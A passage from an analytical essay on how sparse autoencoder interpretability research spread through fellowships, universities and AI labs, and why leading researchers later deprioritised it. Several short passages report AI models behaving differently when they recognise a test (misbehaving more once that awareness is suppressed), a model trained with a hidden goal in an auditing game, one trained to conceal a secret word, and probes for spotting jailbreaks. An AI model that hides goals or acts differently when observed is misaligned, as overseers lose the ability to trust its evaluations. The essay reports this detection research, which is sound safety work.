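In July 2024 that work produced an open tool that uses a language model to describe what each latent responds to. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites the tool. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), by researchers at EleutherAI and Northwestern University, followed in October and applied the approach to several models and SAE designs. It credits Cunningham and colleagues with proposing SAEs as an answer to polysemanticity, whereas OpenAI and DeepMind took their baselines from Anthropic. The group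 also released SAEs for small Pythia models. In November 2026, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) still drew on these and on the SAEs Marks had released.

EleutherAI cannot serve as a control group, because its interest in SAEs came partly from a project that MATS had also supported. That project would probably have gone ahead without MATS, and EleutherAI would then have taken up the method anyway.

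### Universities and other sciences

The clearest signs of independent uptake come from subjects far from AI safety. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applied the TopK design to summaries of astronomy and computer science papers, two months after OpenAI published its version. In this study the "activations" were embeddings of whole texts. With 16 active latents, the error for astronomy papers followed

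error = 0.61 × n^−0.12

so doubling the number of latents reduced the error by about 8%. The study followed OpenAI in its design and in fitting scaling laws, and it has no evident connection to a fellowship.

SAE work later spread to medicine and biology. *An X-Ray is Worth 15 Features*, from October 2024, used SAEs to generate radiology reports, and Korznikov and colleagues cite another paper on whether SAEs can help interpret models of gene expression. The radiology paper is a less clear example of outside work than its subject suggests, because it appears on GreaterWrong's *sparse autoencoders saes*, a dated list of LessWrong posts that also includes Nanda's replication and the launch of Neuronpedia. The researchers may have learned about SAEs on the same forum as the fellows.

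University work on language models is harder to separate from the fellowships. In May 2024, a team including Eric Michaud and Max Tegmark of MIT used SAEs to find features that a single direction cannot capture, some of them circular. One co-author, Wes Gurnee, had already written papers with Nanda and later joined Anthropic.

University researchers could interest their students without MATS. *Mechanistic?* (2024) quotes someone who had asked pre-doctoral researchers what excited them most and "overwhelmingly" heard mechanistic interpretability. It also quotes a less enthusiastic 2023 comment by Shauli Ravfogel, who thought many claims in a recent post were already in the literature and strongly suspected that the autoencoder was unnecessary for many of them. If other established language researchers agreed, that would help explain why students were keen before many university groups began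 publishing on SAEs.

### Counting papers by year and by tie

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the most useful yearly figures. They are based at the University of Luxembourg, so their selection is at least not a fellowship's list of its own successes. Adding up their figures by subject gives these totals for the 138 studies they included:

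| Year | Studies |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 |
| 2024 | 18 |
| 2025 | 53 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 66 |

They rightly warn that this is not a growth curve. They searched mainly for work from 2024 onwards and dated each study by the version they cited. Cunningham's September 2023 paper therefore counts as 2024, the year he presented it at a conference, and OpenAI's June 2024 paper counts as 2025. The survey also focuses on language research, so it leaves out most work on images and biology.

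*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports similar growth on a smaller scale from a broader search, in which the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" returned 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024 in one academic database. These counts are far too low to measure the field. A database of journals and conferences can miss the main SAE papers that Anthropic published on its own website and the blog posts that fellows often wrote.

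No published count separates SAE papers by fellowship ties, but a rough one can be made from the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues. Its main text cites 16 of the 18 SAE works in the survey's total for 2024.

| Known ties of the authors | Works |
|---|---|
| At least one current or former fellow | 5 |
| A MATS mentor, but no confirmed fellow | 3 |
| Neither | 8 |

Half of the works therefore have no identified tie. Correcting the dates hardly changes this share. Moving Cunningham's paper back to 2023 and adding five papers that first appeared in 2024 brings the total to 20. Nine or ten of those have no identified tie, depending on how one classifies the MIT paper.

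The sample is small, and some authors in the last row may have unrecorded ties. The first row also overstates what MATS contributed, because it includes *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic project on which Cunningham was one of 22 authors. Still, the counts don't seem to fit the view that fellowships created the surge, or the view that they only supported people who would have published anyway. Eight unconnected works out of 16 is surprisingly many for the first view, and five works with fellows as authors is a lot for the second, given that perhaps 6 to 12 people in the programme worked on SAEs that winter.

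### From fellowships and grants to laboratories

People also moved from the funded programmes into companies, so the groups overlap. The clearest example is Cunningham, a former MATS fellow who had been training SAEs for about a year when he appeared as an author of *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2024. The following month, he and Tom Conerly published a comparison of OpenAI's TopK SAEs and DeepMind's Gated SAEs with Anthropic's standard design. DeepMind's researchers cited it in July, when they found, as he had, that latents which are active very often tend to be hard to interpret. Cunningham was still on Anthropic's team in 2025, as one of 27 authors of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, according to the reference in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025).

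Conmy took a similar route, though his early support was a charitable grant rather than a fellowship. The LTFF paid for him to work with Nanda before he became joint first author of the Gated SAE paper at DeepMind. He also scaled the team's software up to Gemma, trained the transcoders for Gemma Scope and led the public release.

Callum McDougall's work shows that public tools could play a similar part. DeepMind's raters used his open-source program for viewing latents in early 2024. He co-authored Anthropic's paper that May, and *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) credits him as first author of Gemma Scope 2, Google's 2025 release for models of up to 27 billion parameters. There is no clear evidence that he was a fellow when he learned the method, so his career is better evidence for the value of building tools in public than for that of fellowships.

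The laboratories gained people who already knew the method's weak points and needed little training. This was quite valuable in 2024, when Anthropic was recruiting in a very small field. But if Anthropic could not have hired Cunningham, it would have hired someone else, so the fellowship contributed only whatever he added beyond what the next candidate would have. That was probably modest, since he was one of 22 authors.

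### Why the comparison is imperfect

Hardly anyone working on SAEs in 2024 was free of the fellowships' influence, so work done outside them is not a clean comparison group. OpenAI's researchers cited Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small, DeepMind built on fellows' papers, and students at universities with no link to MATS could use SAELens. Without the fellowships, some of this work might have been slower or might not have happened, so counting all of it as independent overstates how much SAE research would have been done anyway.

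Fellows depended just as much on the laboratories, for models to study and often for ideas. At the end of its June 2024 paper, OpenAI's team suggested that TopK should fix only the average number of active latents. Bussmann and Leask made that change in December with BatchTopK, but DeepMind's JumpReLU had already let the number vary in July, using a different method. Without the two fellows' paper, other researchers would still have had a workable alternative, and someone else would probably have tried the obvious change to TopK.

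Fellows may also have discouraged outsiders. Once a MATS team had published on attention layers, a doctoral student had less reason to spend a year on the same idea. Fellows did some work that outsiders would otherwise have done, so the outside papers of 2024 understate what outsiders would have produced without them.

Some of the fellows expected to do alignment research even without MATS, so if the programme had not existed, some of the papers in the first row of the table would have been in the last row instead.

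These biases work in different directions, and there is no good way to measure them. They matter least for the expensive projects. The laboratories needed almost nothing from fellows except conversation to develop TopK, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, and would very likely have developed them on a similar schedule without the fellowships. The biases matter more for the many smaller papers, because those relied much more on shared tools and ready-made SAEs.

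## What happened after leading mentors changed course

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was making SAE research a lower priority. Nanda led the team and was the most prominent mentor of fellows working on SAEs, so the announcement is a test of how much SAE research depended on mentors.

Other researchers might have turned away simply because they found the team's published reasons convincing, so it matters how strong those reasons were.

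### Probing tests

Researchers often train a probe on a model's activations to detect things like harmful requests. SAEs seemed well suited to this because, if each latent represents one concept, a probe that uses only a few latents should need fewer examples and be less easily misled by accidental patterns in the training data.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a tweet was happy. They trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they used Gemma Scope to convert the same activations into latents, then kept the 16 or 128 whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

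They asked whether SAE probes would help a researcher who already had five standard methods. For each task, the researcher tries every method on validation data, picks the best and applies it to new test data. Adding a method can make the test result worse. Suppose logistic regression, one of the standard methods, scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.88 on test data. The researcher picks the SAE probe and scores 0.02 lower on the test data than with logistic regression. With plenty of balanced training data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

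The team had expected little from SAEs under such easy conditions, so it made the tasks harder in four ways.

| Condition | What the team changed | Comparison | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Standard methods with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | "Yes" examples made up 5% to 95% of the data | Standard methods with and without SAE probes | No average gain |
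| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels corrupted | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
| Covariate shift | Eight tasks with altered test data, such as text in another language | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The last two rows compare the methods directly because researchers cannot use validation data to choose a method when its labels are wrong or it differs from the test data. SAE probes won on some individual tasks, but the team found no reliable way to predict which ones.

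SAEs also helped the team find faults in the datasets. One latent predicted whether sentences were grammatical about as accurately as the official labels of a well-known test, because so many of the labels were wrong. But the team could find similar problems by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

A few months earlier, the team had posted more encouraging results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called the new ones "substantially more negative". Promising results had repeatedly disappeared when they looked for a stronger standard method, and they found this discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win". That preference makes the study more credible. Its main limit is that it covers only one use of SAEs.

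MATS had helped to spread SAEs, but it also supported this study, which produced some of the strongest evidence against them. Its entry for the paper lists Joshua Engels as a fellow, and Nanda was a co-author. The study might have gone ahead without MATS, though, because Engels and Subhash Kantamneni were both doctoral researchers at MIT.

### SAEs on untrained models

Another result cast doubt on the scores that had made SAEs look successful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These models had learned nothing, so a good score could not mean that an SAE had found something the model had learned.

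The University of Bristol team used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents, then used its descriptions to judge whether another text had the right words highlighted. As a control, the researchers gave a trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, which left no consistent pattern to find.

The control scored close to chance, as expected. But in many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap between the two was wider in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one.

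A random model can score well because it still handles each word consistently, so an SAE can find a latent that responds only to one word, and a language model can easily describe that latent. Heap and colleagues found that latents in the random models responded mostly to one or a few tokens, while latents in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The SAEs had found a difference between random and trained models that the usual score did not reflect. This is stronger evidence against the score than against SAEs, but researchers had relied on such scores throughout the surge.

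Reconstruction accuracy can be similarly misleading. Three of the four SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial data explained about 71% of the variance but missed more than 90% of the true features.

### Google DeepMind's results

The DeepMind team had meanwhile tried SAEs on a single safety task, detecting users with harmful intentions. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe this work in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Some prompts included a jailbreak, text meant to get round a model's refusals. Others looked harmful but were not, such as a request to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

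The researchers trained their probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected a probe using a few SAE latents to generalize better, because those latents would represent the concepts that mattered.

The SAE probes instead generalized worse than an ordinary linear probe, which scored 0.999 out of 1 on the new prompts. The best single latent could not fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

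To find out whether the SAEs had lost information, the team also trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations. These probes scored lower than probes trained on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on the new ones. The SAEs had discarded information that mattered mainly for the new prompts.

This experiment was a little unfair to SAEs. One of the latents that best separated the two training sets did so by responding to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the methods, so the linear probes benefited from the SAEs having exposed faults in the data.

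Smith and colleagues called their results disheartening but said they would not have changed direction because of them alone. They also cited the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, other laboratories' failures to steer models or remove knowledge with SAEs, and known faults such as absorption. They thought SAEs would have produced more clear successes by then if they were a major advance, and suspected that the field was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". They still expected SAEs to help explain puzzling behaviour in models, and named Matryoshka SAEs, which MATS fellows had helped to develop, as a hopeful sign.

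### Replies to the negative results

Marks, who had led the work on sparse feature circuits and was now at Anthropic, argued that probing was a poor test of SAEs. Even a perfect SAE, with a clear latent for every concept in the model, might not produce better probes. In his view, the experiments had instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts.

A reader in the same LessWrong discussion gave two reasons to expect SAEs to lose. Latents contain less information than the activations they come from, which puts a probe on latents at a disadvantage. The model's concept of harmful intent might also differ slightly from the one in the researchers' labels, in which case an SAE that correctly found the model's concept would lose to a probe trained on the labels. The reader suggested that predicting what the model would do next, such as whether it would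 refuse, would be a fairer test.

This is a good objection, and Smith and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They wrote that, in hindsight, they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of data. Nanda replied on practical grounds that safety researchers need to detect harmful intent, and if linear probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs whatever the reason. He would have accepted a slightly worse score, but thought that such a large gap meant the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

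Defenders could also point to tasks where SAEs had done well. In an "auditing game" at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that one of the teams with access to an SAE won easily. SAEs also beat established methods at suggesting why some newspaper headlines attract more clicks than others. In both cases, the people using SAEs did not know beforehand what they were looking for.

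Even these successes became less impressive as researchers tried simpler methods. Marks acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well in the auditing game. Deleting gendered words had worked well for telling professors from nurses, a task that had produced one of the best practical results for SAEs. Marks thought such findings should lower expectations of interpretability as a whole, since they showed that some problems could be solved without looking inside the model.

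The replies show that the probing results do not settle whether SAEs find a model's real concepts. The replies are a weaker objection to DeepMind's decision about how much effort SAEs deserved, because a method can describe a model fairly well and still be a poor use of most of a field's time.

### Nanda's change of view and his stream

By February 2025, Nanda was telling MATS applicants that SAE projects were a past interest. His stream had therefore begun to change before DeepMind's announcement, around the time the probing study came out.

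In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he had once thought SAEs could be a game changer. He now considered them "a fairly useful tool" that did not deserve the attention they had received. He said they had become "a bit of a craze in the field for most of 2024" and traced this to the two papers of autumn 2023, one by Cunningham's team and one by Anthropic.

He also admitted writing the March announcement "slightly provocatively" to help move the field away from SAEs, and thought the field had since "corrected a fair bit". This is unusually direct evidence of a leading mentor trying to influence what other people studied, though it does not show how much of the correction he caused.

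His team explained the change more fully in December 2025, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda and his co-authors, including Engels, wrote that they had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024. They said they had spent too long improving the balance between accuracy and sparsity without knowing what a better score would let them do. They also felt they had learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could provide an interpretable description of any activation. Those six months included the whole main phase of the winter 2023–24 MATS round.

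The team now recommended starting with a practical problem and trying the simplest method first. Its main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model appeared never to misbehave, but it had often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the most effective direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did not do better.

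One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely predict how the most important discoveries will be used, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. On this view, a field that demands practical results within ten years will miss the largest advances. The argument is reasonable for basic research in general, but it is not a reason to choose SAEs over other long-term projects.

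MATS's current profile of Nanda describes a stream built on the new approach. Fellows are to identify problems that stand in the way of safe advanced AI and use whatever method suits them, such as studying a model's internals or simply reading its written reasoning and changing parts of it to see what happens. The suggested topics include detecting deception and finding out why a model did something worrying, but not SAEs.

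In one project that Nanda supervised at MATS, for example, Bartosz Cywiński and his co-authors trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it, then compared ways of recovering the word. SAEs were among several methods that worked a fair amount of the time, including some that did not look inside the model at all. A fellow in early 2024 might instead have started with an SAE and looked for a use for it.

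Nanda's stream did not shrink after the change. According to the profile, he has now worked with about 60 fellows and wants more. New fellows kept arriving but worked on a different subject, which suggests that their mentor's interests strongly influenced what they studied. Other former fellows were also changing subjects. Nanda praised Hoagy Cunningham's recent work at Anthropic on using probes to detect dangerous requests, two years after Cunningham had helped to introduce SAEs.

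### SAE research in 2025 and 2026

SAE research did not fall steeply outside Nanda's stream. In the survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues, the number of SAE studies almost tripled from 2024 to 2025 and rose again in 2026. The survey exaggerates the growth, and a paper from mid-2025 could easily have been under way before DeepMind's announcement in March. But most of the 2026 papers probably began after the announcement, so researchers were still choosing SAEs despite it.

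The method was also spreading to subjects where the argument about safety mattered less. The anonymous notes *Why SAEs Suddenly Everywhere* (2026) list at least ten SAE papers at NeurIPS 2025 and five at ICLR 2026, on subjects including image generation and pathology, but they don't explain how the papers were counted, so the figures are only a rough indication. In *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Formal et al. (2026) used SAEs to build a search system that achieved top results on a standard multilingual test. Whether each latent matches a true feature of the model matters little in search, as long as the system finds the right documents.

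Researchers also kept proposing new designs. *SoftSAE* (2026) lets the number of active latents depend on the input, as BatchTopK and JumpReLU had done in 2024. Although Google DeepMind had made SAE research a lower priority, it released a second public collection of SAEs, Gemma Scope 2, later in 2025.

Estimates of staff numbers also suggest that SAEs remained popular. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, compared with 50 to 100 on SAEs and related methods. The two groups may overlap, and the review's compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, according to its introduction. Still, if the figures are roughly right, the pragmatic approach Nanda preferred had not replaced the SAE research he had left.

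There were signs of decline too. Goodfire, an interpretability company, had released a public SAE-based tool for exploring and steering Llama 3. In February 2026 it added a note to *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* saying it no longer supported the demo or API. It gave no reason there, so the decision may have been commercial.

### Anthropic's circuit tracing and safety assessments

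Anthropic changed direction in the same month as DeepMind but stayed much closer to SAEs. Its circuit-tracing work, published in March 2025, used cross-layer transcoders, which build on the transcoders that Dunefsky and Chlenski had studied as MATS fellows. A latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer. This lets researchers follow a chain of latents from the prompt to the model's answer.

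Whether this counts as leaving SAEs behind is partly a matter of names. Christopher Potts of Stanford, in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a set of notes on a comic song he wrote about the field, points out that these methods share a common form. Another of Anthropic's designs, the crosscoder, computes its latents from several layers at once:

h = f(Σₗ Wₗaₗ + b)

Here aₗ is the activation vector at layer l, and f is a function such as ReLU. If the sum has only one layer, this is the encoder of an ordinary SAE. Counting only papers with "sparse autoencoder" in the title would therefore show a decline partly caused by a change in vocabulary.

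Mentors also kept working on this wider family of methods. Nanda co-wrote a post, *The Circuits Research Landscape*, with Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic. The other contributors included Curt Tigges and Johnny Lin, who had built SAE tools, and Tom McGrath, whose open-source SAEs Nanda had helped fund.

Anthropic continued to use ordinary SAEs in its safety work. In a June 2026 update from its interpretability team, Kevin Der and colleagues called SAEs "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". Anthropic's researchers look for transcripts in which a model has behaved worryingly and examine which latents were active. The active latents may point to something more general, such as distress or an awareness of being tested. The company used SAE features this way for the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, its published assessment of that model.

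Der and his colleagues were trying to make the results easier to read. An ordinary SAE gives a separate list of latents for every token, so a 500-token answer with 50 active latents per token produces 25,000 latent activations. They averaged the model's activations over the whole answer and trained an SAE on the average, which reduces the list to about 50 latents.

In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The ordinary SAE's most active latents concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the averaged version's top latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge chose the averaged latents as the better full description of an answer 77% of the time. They were worse for picking out one answer from ten, with 74% correct compared with 95% for the ordinary latents.

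The three researchers did this work through the Anthropic Fellows Program. Fellowships were still producing SAE research in 2026, but the company that had popularised the method ran this fellowship.

### Automated research on SAEs

Not all MATS fellows had given up on SAEs either. David Chanin, who had helped discover absorption, continued to work on them in MATS 7.1, apparently the extension of the winter 2024–25 round. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, published in March 2026, describes how he gave the AI model Claude a benchmark with about 16,000 artificial features and asked it to improve the best existing design. The design's score for detecting features rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight. Within another day, with occasional help from Chanin, it reached 0.97, matching a probe trained on the correct answers.

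Claude's most original change came from a 2010 paper that Chanin had not known. After the usual encoding step, the SAE computes what its reconstruction missed and uses this to correct the latents' strengths. In the earlier example with three directions in a plane, when features 1 and 2 both had strength 1, the encoder gave each a strength of ½, so the reconstruction was only half of x. Passing the missing half through the encoder gives another ¼ for each. Claude's version adds 0.3 times that, raising each strength to 0.575. When only one feature is active, the reconstruction is already exact, so the extra step changes nothing.

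Chanin could not show that the improvements carried over to real language models. The correction step seemed to fail on those models at the strength that had worked best on artificial data. Properly testing a single change could also cost more than $1,000. Another researcher warned that an AI system can try so many ideas that some will raise the score by luck, and Chanin agreed that this had probably happened to some extent.

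Automation also makes the number of new designs a weaker measure of interest in SAEs. In 2024 each design usually took a newcomer months. By 2026 one person could test many in a few days, so new designs could keep appearing even if fewer people cared about the method.

### Mentors, evidence or laboratories?

The influence of mentors, evidence and laboratories is hard to separate because the same people were involved in all three. Nanda co-wrote both the probing study and DeepMind's announcement, led the laboratory team that changed direction, and then changed what he offered fellows. In his case the evidence seems to have come first. His doubts grew as SAEs failed on several tasks, and the published account of those failures is detailed enough for others to check.

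Potts gives more weight to who was criticising SAEs when he explains the change in the wider field. In August 2024 he had publicly called the rapid convergence on SAEs premature because no record of successes justified it. He writes that "most negative evaluations of SAEs carried little weight" until influential supporters began to criticise the method. Attitudes then changed so abruptly that he considered the reaction as irrational as the earlier enthusiasm.

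Potts has a stake in this debate because he works on rival methods and helped create AxBench, a test on which SAEs steered models less well than simple alternatives. Researchers also had little negative evidence to ignore before 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies in which SAEs had failed to help on a practical task. But Makelov and colleagues had published a clear warning in May 2024, and the surge continued for months afterwards. Potts is probably right that criticism from insiders made people take the evidence more seriously, and Nanda evidently expected this effect.

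Anthropic's change of course cannot have been a response to DeepMind's, because its circuit-tracing papers came out within days of DeepMind's announcement and must have taken many months to prepare. The changes also differed in direction. DeepMind moved towards simple probes and practical tasks, while Anthropic built more elaborate versions of sparse autoencoders.

The common-source explanation only partly predicts this. The timing fits, but members of a single circle that was losing interest in SAEs should have moved in roughly the same direction. Funders and programme managers do not fit well either, because the LTFF had raised its bar for interpretability, and MATS had planned to reduce the subject's share of places, about a year before the laboratories changed course.

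The continued growth in papers is strong evidence that SAE research no longer depended on Nanda's encouragement by 2025, but weaker evidence about how the surge began. By 2025 newcomers had SAELens, Neuronpedia, hundreds of ready-made SAEs and a large literature, much of it the work of former fellows and their mentors. SAE research could therefore have needed mentors to get started in early 2024 and still have continued without them a year later.
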